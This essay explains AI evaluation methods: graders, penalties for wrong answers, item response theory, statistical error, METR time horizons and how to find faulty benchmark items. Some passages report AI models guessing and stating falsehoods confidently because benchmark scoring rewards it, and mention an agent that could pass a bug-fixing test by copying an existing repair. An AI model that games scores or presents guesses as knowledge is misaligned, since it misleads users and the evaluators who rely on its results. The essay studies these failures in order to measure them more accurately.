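A simple grading procedure can be more accurate than an elaborate one. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared several ways of setting up a model grader. Giving the model one complete rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any of the complex methods did, while splitting the rubric into separate criteria gave consistently worse results. In several cases, the model with the single rubric was at least as accurate as human graders without subject expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good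 reason to replace non-experts with models, but a weaker reason to replace experts.

Evidence that a grader is accurate has to come from the evaluator's own task, because a grader that does well on short factual answers may do badly on laboratory plans. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for a comparison with human judgments on a representative sample. Before using a grader, the evaluator should have at least two experts grade the same sample independently. If the experts often disagree, the rubric needs revision, and a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it grades well. The evaluator should also test the grader on answers designed to fool it, such as a confident, well-organized plan with one fatal error. The evaluator should repeat the comparison when the tested model or the rubric changes, since newer models write more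 detailed answers that raise scoring questions the rubric doesn't settle.

### The pull toward what a machine can score

Evaluators who decide to score everything automatically tend to drop tasks that are hard to score. The network therefore wants evaluators to treat automation as a separate design decision and ask whether it would distort the target. At the firm, engineers can easily write an automatic test for a wrong calculation, but not for a menu that covers the text beneath it. If they keep only the bugs for which they can write a test in ten minutes, most of the 30 interface bugs in the blueprint may disappear. The evaluation will then measure the repair of calculation faults, although its title still refers to bugs in general.

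The target can also shrink while the items stay the same. After a few months of "passed" results, people may forget that the firm's tests are only partial evidence that a patch breaks nothing else. A sensible compromise is to use the tests as a first filter and have developers judge what the tests can't. In OpenAI's GDPval, trained reviewers grade professional work as a whole. OpenAI cites it as an example of scoring that takes a lot of effort but is increasingly necessary.

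### Guessing

All these rules have to assign a score to a response such as "I don't know". Most benchmarks give it zero, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it responds "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 68 and makes 32 false statements. Guessing would raise its place on a leaderboard, though most people would rather rely on a model that doesn't guess.

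Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring is one reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, because even a poor guess has some chance of being right. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so their models end up guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up facts. The reasoning about the best strategy is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Finding that out would take experiments that train models under different scoring rules.

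The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −x. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score

p − (1 − p)x

from answering. Suppose we want it to answer only when p is above a threshold t. At p = t, answering and not answering should be worth the same, so t − (1 − t)x = 0, which gives

x = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score from answering is (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t.

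| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues' paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which doesn't fit their formula. The second row is the traditional correction for a multiple-choice test with four options. With this penalty, a student gains nothing on average by guessing blindly, but still gains on average by ruling out one option and guessing among the other three. Several large exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

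Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, because a test taker can't make a good decision about whether to answer without knowing the penalty for a wrong answer. They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks. A separate test of honesty would have little effect if every other test still rewarded guessing.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the company Artificial Analysis built on this principle. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software, which models answer without tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that no answer is better than a wrong one. A grading model marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose this grading model because it matched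 human graders better than three alternatives did.

The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a correct one earns, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't get fully right. If A is the share of correct answers and h is the hallucination rate,

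index = 100 × (A − h(1 − A))

In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 percent each. But GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16 percent correctly, but its hallucination rate of 26 percent gives an index of about −6. It scored higher than GPT-5 because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

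Some of the most knowledgeable models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort setting, although Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on AA-Omniscience.

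The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 percent of the questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent on the rest, about 24 percent of all its responses are false. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered anything would score 0 on the index, enough for fourth place in the first results. No model came close to doing this, but the possibility shows why the index should be reported with accuracy. The word "confident" is also vague, and a model that takes it to mean 90 percent sure will lose points by not answering questions where it was 70 percent sure.

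### When abstaining belongs to the target

With a penalty for wrong answers, the score depends both on what the system can do and on how well it judges its own chances of being right. That judgment belongs in the target if a wrong answer harms the user more than no answer does, and if somebody or something can take over when the system declines. For example, a tenant who learns that a clause needs a lawyer is better off than one who relies on a mistranslation.

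A test of what a model could do for someone with bad intentions should not score a wrong answer lower than no answer. A model that doesn't answer when it is only 30 percent sure would look harmless, yet an attacker could take its guesses and try them out. The evaluator should ask for an answer every time and score only whether it is right. The same applies when users can check a suggestion in seconds, because a wrong guess then wastes little of their time.

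The agent's job at the firm includes declining bugs it is unsure about. If it hands a bug back, a developer fixes it as before and the firm loses almost nothing, but a bad merge may reach customers before anyone notices. Kalai and colleagues think that penalties based on real harm are impractical for general benchmarks, whose users have different things at stake, but the firm has only one use to consider. Suppose a good fix saves a developer two hours, and finding and undoing a bad one takes eight. A wrong patch should then lose four times as many points as a correct one earns, so the agent should merge only when it is at least 80 percent sure.

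An agent that merges 80 good patches and 20 bad ones gets 80 − 4 × 20 = 0 points under this rule, so it saves the firm no time. One that merges 70 good patches and five bad ones, and hands back the other 25 bugs, gets 50. Right-or-wrong scoring would have ranked the first agent higher. The firm has to tell the agent about the rule and give it a way to hand a bug back, both in the test and afterwards. The firm should also record whether the agent fixed each bug, handed it back or merged a bad patch, so that it can recalculate the scores without rerunning the test if the estimate of eight hours turns out to be wrong.

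## Combining item scores into a statement about the capability

The firm now has a score for each of its 100 bugs, and the manager wants a single statement about the agent. Even if every score is right, the firm has to choose a way of combining them, and each way assumes something about the capability. For example, the firm gives one point for a good fix and takes away four for a bad merge, so adding up the points assumes that four good fixes always make up for one bad merge. That's sensible if the bad merge only wastes developers' time, but not if it deletes customer records.

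Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators constantly make such assumptions but rarely state them. Jo and Wilson apply several theories of capability from educational testing to the same model answers.

### The average

Most published AI scores are averages, and the theory behind an average is classical test theory, the source of the reliability coefficient. For a single item i, Jo and Wilson write its formula as

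φᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

where φᵢ is the observed score, θᵢ is the system's long-run success rate on that item, and εᵢ is the error of one attempt. The capability is the average of θᵢ over all items. The errors have to average out to zero and be unrelated to ability.

An average gives every item the same weight, so an agent that fixes 60 easy bugs and 10 hard ones gets the same score as one that fixes 50 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. This suits the firm, whose target is a domain of tasks. Its blueprint sets the mix of bugs to match its real work, so the average estimates the share of such bugs the agent would fix. On a benchmark whose designers took whatever questions they could find, the average depends just as much on the mix, but the mix wasn't chosen to represent any domain of tasks.

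### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. Its usual formula for the chance that a system with ability θ gets item i right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b.

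| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

An item with a discrimination of 3 nearly separates systems above its difficulty from those below it. An item with a discrimination near zero provides very little information about a system's capability, because weak and strong systems pass it about equally often. A faulty answer key can cause such low discrimination.

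To estimate these quantities, evaluators run many systems on the same items and look for the values that best explain which systems got which items right. The scale has no natural zero, so Jo and Wilson set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the group's average, and the same system would get a different number in a stronger group.

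Two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose four bugs have discriminations of 2, 2, 1 and 0.5, and two agents fix three bugs each. Under this formula, the estimate depends on the total discrimination of the items a system gets right. The agent that misses the last bug has a total of 5, so it gets a higher estimate than the agent that misses the first, which has a total of 3.5. Difficulty has no such effect when both agents take the same test. If all items discriminate equally, two agents that each fix 70 of the same 100 bugs get the same estimate, even if one of them fixed harder bugs. Difficulty matters when systems take different tests, because 70 percent on a hard set indicates more ability than 70 percent on an easy one.

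The theory also shows which items are worth using. The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the system has an even chance of success. An item it would pass 98 percent of the time gives about a thirteenth as much. Adaptive tests use this to choose each next question, so they need fewer for the same precision. *Humanity's First Exam* used item response theory to decide which questions to publish, selecting 28 of its 136 groups of questions, partly for their discrimination. Model rankings on the published part correlate at 0.97 with rankings on the whole set. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the whole set includes the published questions.

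The firm would gain little from this theory. It is testing one agent, so it would have to run many others on the same bugs to estimate how difficult each bug is. The manager would then receive an ability score such as 0.8, which somebody would have to convert back into a share of bugs fixed. The firm would also need separate evidence that a single trait explains success on all the items, because using one ability score assumes this.

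### Skills that an item requires

Skill-mastery models, which specialists call cognitive diagnostic models, replace the single ability with a list of skills that a test taker either has or lacks. Somebody first fills in a table of the skills each item requires. For three of the firm's bugs, it might look like this:

| Bug report | Interpreting a vague report | Tracing a fault across files | Handling dates |
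|---|---|---|---|
| "The invoice total is wrong for some customers" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter leaves out the last day, with steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Some bookings are missing from the monthly page" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each item also has a slip probability s, the chance that an agent with all the required skills fails it, and a guess probability g, the chance that an agent missing any of those skills succeeds.

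The model must also specify how skills combine. Under the "all skills needed" rule, an agent that lacks any required skill can only guess. This rule suits a sum such as 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. The "any one suffices" rule suits items that can be solved in several ways, such as finding a fault by either reading the code or running it step by step. Suppose an agent can trace faults and handle dates but can't interpret vague reports. If the slip probability is 0.1 and the guess probability is 0.05, its chance of success on the missing bookings item is 5 percent under the first rule and 90 percent under the second.

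If the table is right, the result is more useful than an average. A firm that learns the agent handles dates but not vague reports knows which bugs to keep for its developers. But nobody can fill in the table just by looking at the bugs. If the third bug also requires knowing how hotels record a late checkout, and the table omits that skill, the agent's failures will count against skills it has.

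### One set of answers, several conclusions

Jo and Wilson tested these theories on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered questions from eight tasks, including finding a rhyme, spotting sarcasm, recommending a film and judging whether an argument is valid. Each task had 146 to 500 questions. For every question, Jo and Wilson drew 20 rewordings from a stock of about 150 that other researchers had prepared and checked by hand. They also asked the models each question 20 times in its original wording.

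The average score on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower on the original wording than on the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On a task about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models outscored larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but the order reversed in both families on the rewordings. A benchmark with one wording per question can therefore produce the wrong ranking of models as well as the wrong scores.

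Jo and Wilson also report that performance on a single question varied by 10 to 50 points across wordings. This figure is less convincing because they seem to have asked each rewording only once, which mixes the effect of wording with chance. A model that got a question right on a random half of its attempts would show a variation of 50 points even if wording made no difference. The gap between the averages doesn't have this problem, because it is based on thousands of answers. A smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found gaps of up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions. All of these models are now old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

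Averages and item response theory ranked seven models in mostly the same order. Item response theory separated some models that the averages couldn't, and used fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory produced different ability estimates for them because one task had harder questions.

The skill estimates depended more on the theory. Under the plain skill-mastery model, poor film recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. Jo and Wilson then used a network model, in which some skills depend on others, and added a skill for knowledge of the world. Missing knowledge could now explain many of the same failures, so the estimates of the AI models' social reasoning were markedly higher. A developer might respond to the first result by training a model on social situations, but to the second by giving it more facts about films.

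Seven models are very few for estimating the difficulty of hundreds of questions, and the experiment included no independent measure of social reasoning that could show which estimate was closer. Jo and Wilson call it a proof of concept and don't recommend one theory over the others. They advise evaluators to state what a higher score should mean and, where feasible, to analyze the results under more than one theory. They accept that developers may use a quick average to check whether today's version beats yesterday's, but point out that people later reuse the same scores for much larger claims.

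### Why errors on different items are not independent

All these theories treat whatever ability doesn't explain as chance that is independent from item to item, so it cancels out over a long test. Jo and Wilson consider this fairly reasonable for people but not for current AI systems. They extend the classical formula to

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where s is the effect of the item's wording, r the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses, and g the effect of context such as the system prompt. Only the last term is chance. If one team writes a whole benchmark in the same style, and that style happens to confuse a model, the wording pushes the score down on item after item.

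More items don't cure this. At a score of 80 percent, the standard deviation of a single item is 0.4. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average over n items is

0.4 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If item scores are uncorrelated, 100 items give a standard error of 4 points. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the error to 9.8 points, and increasing the test to 1,000 items lowers it only to 9.0. The ordinary formula, which assumes no correlation, would give 1.3 points for those 1,000 items.

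Using several wordings of each item helps if they vary the way users' wordings do. The firm's reports already vary this way, because a different customer wrote almost every one and next year's customers will write much as last year's did. The firm's prompt shifts all 100 scores in the same direction, but the firm will keep using that prompt, so its effect is part of the performance the firm wants to measure. Readers of a public benchmark will use their own prompts, so the effect of the benchmark's prompt isn't part of the performance they want to know about.

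If the firm runs the agent five times on each bug, it has 500 results but still only 100 bugs. To estimate the uncertainty in the average score, Jo and Wilson draw items at random with replacement, keep all the results for each item they draw, and recalculate the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average would vary with a different selection of items.

### Accuracy on these items and on all items like them

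NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (on the items tested) from generalized accuracy (on all such items). Evaluators usually report a single percentage without specifying which they mean.

The two have different margins of error, as a pair of hypothetical agents shows. Agent A always fixes the same 80 of the firm's 100 bugs and never the other 20. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of fixing any bug on any try. Telling them apart requires a second run, in which A's results would stay the same and about 32 of B's would change.

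With n items and k tries on each, the standard errors are

for these items: √(within / (n × k))

for all such items: √((between + within / k) / n)

where "within" is the variance across tries on the same item, and "between" is the variance of success rates from item to item. All of A's variance (0.16) is between items, and all of B's is within them.

| After five tries on each of 100 bugs | Agent A | Agent B |
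|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| Standard error for these 100 bugs | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error for all such bugs | 4 points | 1.8 points |

We know exactly how A does on these bugs, but to learn how it does on others, we would have to test it on more bugs rather than give it more tries at the same ones. For B, we would learn as much from an extra try as from an extra bug.

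Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual margin of error is too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the benchmark's own questions. It is valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions, but trying each item several times would narrow it. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore correctly show that one model beat another on a benchmark's questions without giving much reason to expect the same result on similar ones.

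The report also uses generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to item response theory. They estimate a difficulty for each question and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. They gave similar accuracy estimates with still narrower margins of error, but they require further assumptions about the data. According to this analysis, chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond for the AI models tested. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models, so either different questions are hard for people and AI models or the labels were poor.

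These models can also separate the two kinds of variance. In BIG-Bench Hard, Keller and colleagues found a milder version of the contrast between agents A and B. Language models averaged roughly 83 percent both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether arguments are valid. Their scores on the penguin problems varied more between questions and less between repeated tries at the same question than their scores on the arguments did.

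Generalized accuracy refers to questions similar to those in the benchmark, but for most benchmarks nobody has defined that population or drawn a sample from it, and no statistical model can fix that. The firm defined its population and sampled from it, so it can say which reports its 100 bugs represent, and the wider margin has a clear meaning.

### Succeeding every time

Over five tries, A and B look very different.

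| Over five tries at each bug | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
| Fixed every time | 80% | 33% |

Bugs at the firm mostly arrive once each, so A is not the more reliable employee. Each agent will fail on about 20 of the next hundred bugs, and if a software release contains five fixes, each has about a one in three chance of getting them all right. Consistency across tries would matter directly if the firm gave the agent the same job every night.

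For one-off bugs, A and B differ in what the firm can do about their failures. A's failures probably have something in common, such as vague reports, and if developers can identify it, they can fix those bugs themselves. B's failures follow no pattern, so the firm would need to check every patch. If it had a dependable automatic check, though, B would be the better choice, because a few retries would fix almost everything. Five runs per bug take little work compared with preparing the bugs, so the firm should report the average, the share of bugs fixed every time and the share fixed at least once.

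*Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark of elementary tasks from Google researchers, makes consistency its main score. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated the chance of success on four tries out of four. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimate is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C counts the ways of choosing four answers. A question with six correct answers scores 1, and a question with five scores 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

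| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged only 86 percent on whole families. A model with an independent 1 percent chance of error on each try would succeed 16 times in a row only 85 percent of the time, so a family score of 86 percent doesn't mean that a model gets 14 percent of easy questions wrong. The stricter family score is useful because it spreads out models that bunch together near the top. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on families. The family score also magnifies the effect of rare events.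 Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6 percent of tries, but those refusals lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In most of the failing families at the top of the table, only one of the four questions caused trouble, and it was often the same question for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. People saw the four questions as the same task, but that one was evidently harder for models, so "inconsistency" only partly describes the failures.

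Human volunteers answered one question from each family, once, and got 90.8 percent right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them to answer 16 times, so the benchmark doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores measure performance on known weak spots, not on everyday requests.

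### Human working time as a scale

A percentage depends on the mix of items, and an ability estimate depends on the group of models that set the scale. METR partly avoids these dependencies by measuring difficulty in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model would have a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

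METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In effect this is item response theory with a human clock in place of the estimated difficulty. If h is the horizon and t the human time, the curve is

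P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. A reader who hears "four hours" may easily imagine dependable work on half-day tasks, when the model fails half of them.

A 50 percent horizon also doesn't show whether the model resembles agent A or agent B. METR says models lie in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

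The scale assumes that tasks are harder for models when they take people longer. This seems to work for software tasks on average, but *Humanity's First Exam* found models failing questions that took people about a minute. Across its task types, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Those questions were chosen to make models fail, and many involve images, so they don't refute the scale for software, but they are a good reason not to apply a horizon measured on software to other work.

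The tasks are also becoming too short to measure newer models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long many of those would take a human. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding tasks can change what is being measured, because the horizon depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it accepted a slight change in the quantity it was estimating.

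METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

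The main objection is that success on tasks a program can check may not carry over to work that calls for judgment. The update itself supports this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

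*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the projections were other people's extrapolations from an index of many benchmarks, not METR's own measurements. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy, so a large ratio between two different kinds of work is consistent with its view. The growth of the gap is more serious. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. If that continues, the trend on checkable tasks will be a poor guide even to how fast horizons are changing on other work.

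The firm could fit such a curve to its own bugs, since it knows how long a developer took to fix each one. The curve might show that the agent fixes nearly all the ten-minute bugs but only half of those that take a day, which would help the firm forecast results if its mix of work changed. The firm couldn't use the curve to decide which patches to merge, because a new bug's repair time, like the size of the right fix, isn't known beforehand.

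## Checking whether scores behave as the target says they should

Evaluators can calculate an average or a time horizon from item scores even if half the items are faulty. After collecting responses, they can check whether the scores follow the pattern they would expect if the evaluation measured its target.

### Reading the failures

Error analysis means reading responses to find out why a system failed. Suppose the firm's agent fails to fix 20 of its 100 bugs, and a developer reads those 20 transcripts. In 11 cases the agent misunderstood the bug report, and in five it traced the bug to the wrong line of code. In the other four it couldn't download a package that the test computer blocked but the firm's own machines allow. The first 16 failures are evidence about the target, but the last four reflect irrelevant difficulty, so the firm should unblock the package and run those bugs again.

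The developer should read some successful attempts too. If an old repository's history still contains the original repair, the agent can copy it, so passing that item is no evidence that the agent can find a fault.

Scoring sometimes causes most of the faults in a public benchmark. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored on the HELM leaderboard and judged about 30 of them invalid. Of those, 93 percent had grading faults. One question asks what Peter paid for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The question writes its prices with two decimals, but the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so a model could lose the point despite doing the arithmetic correctly. Faults like these can change a ranking substantially. When other researchers revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1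 rose from third-lowest place to second.

### Whether stronger systems pass more often

Evaluators don't have time to read every response to a benchmark with thousands of items, so they need to know where to look first. Item response theory estimates each item's discrimination as part of a larger model, but evaluators can get a simpler measure by correlating models' scores on each item with their scores on all the other items. A high correlation means that models that do well on the other items also tend to pass this one.

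Suppose a question says that a monthly fee of $100 rises by 10 percent a year and asks for the fee after two years. The correct answer is $121, but the question's author added $10 twice and wrote $120 in the key. Six models take the test:

| Model | Score on all other items | A sound item | The fee item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | fail | pass |
| B | 50% | fail | pass |
| C | 60% | fail | fail |
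| D | 70% | pass | pass |
| E | 80% | pass | fail |
| F | 90% | pass | fail |
| Correlation with the other items | | 0.88 | −0.68 |

The weaker models tend to make the same mistake as the item's author and match the wrong answer key, while the two strongest answer correctly and lose the point. Truong and colleagues found real GSM8K answer keys with this fault. The keys treated percentage growth as if it added the same amount each time.

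A flawed task can produce the same pattern even when the answer key is correct. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses heavy slang to ask for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", to test whether models will write negative stereotypes. Models that didn't know "bird" was slang for a woman wrote about actual birds, and did better. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four causes of bad items: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a need for skills outside the target. A low correlation doesn't show which cause is present, so someone still has to read the item.

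Six models are also too few to show that an item is faulty. If passing were unrelated to ability, three passes scattered at random among these six models would give a correlation of −0.68 or lower one time in ten. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. They used correlations between items to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, which experts then reviewed. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84 percent of the flagged questions had real faults.

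Hardy and colleagues developed a more elaborate statistic, which measures how well success on one item predicts success on another without assuming a straight-line relation. On three AI benchmarks, it ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one 86 to 91 percent of the time. The ordinary correlation between items did so about 87 to 89 percent of the time on the same benchmarks, so an evaluator can use this simpler statistic, which a spreadsheet can compute, with very little loss of accuracy.

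All these methods assume that the items mostly measure one ability. On a test that covers several, a good item can correlate negatively with the rest, because the models that are best at its skill may be weak at the others. The firm's bugs probably require several skills, and it is testing only one agent. It could run some older or cheaper agents on the same bugs and use the correlations to choose which bugs to review. It shouldn't delete a bug just because weaker agents fix it more often. If the bug report is clear and the tests are fair, that bug is part of the work the firm wants to delegate. Bugs that every agent fixes can't distinguish between agents, but they belong in the average for the same reason.

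### Faults that only show up across items

Some faults affect a whole group of items in the same way. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) analyzes a set of bAbI questions meant to test basic deduction. A typical question states which animal wolves, sheep and cats each fear, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The paper grouped questions that the same models tended to get right. If the questions measured deduction, the groups should not depend on which animal was the answer. But all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, and a wolf is a natural guess for something to be afraid of, whatever the question states.

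### Comparing the test with other tests

The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. A claim that a benchmark measures an ability needs both convergent evidence, from tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence, from tests of different abilities.

Almost all benchmarks correlate, so convergent evidence is easy to find but discriminant evidence is much harder to obtain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight well-known benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Many leaderboards nevertheless list scores for mathematics, coding and knowledge as if these were unrelated abilities, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive.

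*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. A correlation this low is discriminant evidence, a sign that the two tests measure different abilities, but it may be unreliable because the analysis accepted correlations based on as few as five models.

A check is more informative if it tests a pattern predicted in advance. The bAbI analysis also sorted MMLU-Pro questions into four groups according to which models passed them. One group seemed to require formal, multi-step calculation and another mostly recall. The researchers expected scores on the first group to correlate with scores on two outside tests of formal reasoning, GPQA and Omni-MATH, and they broadly did. Scores on the recall questions correlated less with both. However, GPT-5 proposed the labels after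 reading the questions in each group, and the paper treats the result as descriptive rather than definitive.

### Nomological networks

Freiesleben wants researchers to write down all such expectations before they build a benchmark. He takes the idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 described a "nomological network", a map of how a capability should relate to particular tasks and to other capabilities. On this view, the map gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning. An evaluator needs such a map to make claims about a trait, but not to measure a domain of observable tasks.

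His example is reasoning, and he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The researcher first lists the tasks that make up reasoning, including continuing a number sequence, judging syllogisms and planning. The map also has to show how reasoning relates to other capabilities. In the example, it should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence.

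The second step is to build a benchmark for each task. For number sequences, an item might show 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and ask for the next number. The items have to represent the task and be new to the models. Scores on two sequence benchmarks made by separate teams should also correlate strongly. If they don't, there is no point in going on to reasoning.

Third, the researcher combines the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, does the same for the other capabilities, and checks whether the correlations between these averages across many models match the map. If reasoning correlates with working memory and not with emotional intelligence, the scores fit the theory. Freiesleben accepts that this doesn't prove that one underlying ability causes the scores, but he thinks it partly supports using the human word "reasoning" for models.

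The fourth step, resolving conflicts between the scores and the theory, is the hardest. Some studies suggest that a language model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the two are linked in the theory of human cognition. Either a benchmark is faulty, or the human theory doesn't fit language models, or both, and the correlations alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible starting point, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark can never find out that the theory is wrong. Changing the theory also causes a problem, because it changes what "reasoning" means, and two teams with different theories are then measuring different things under the same name.

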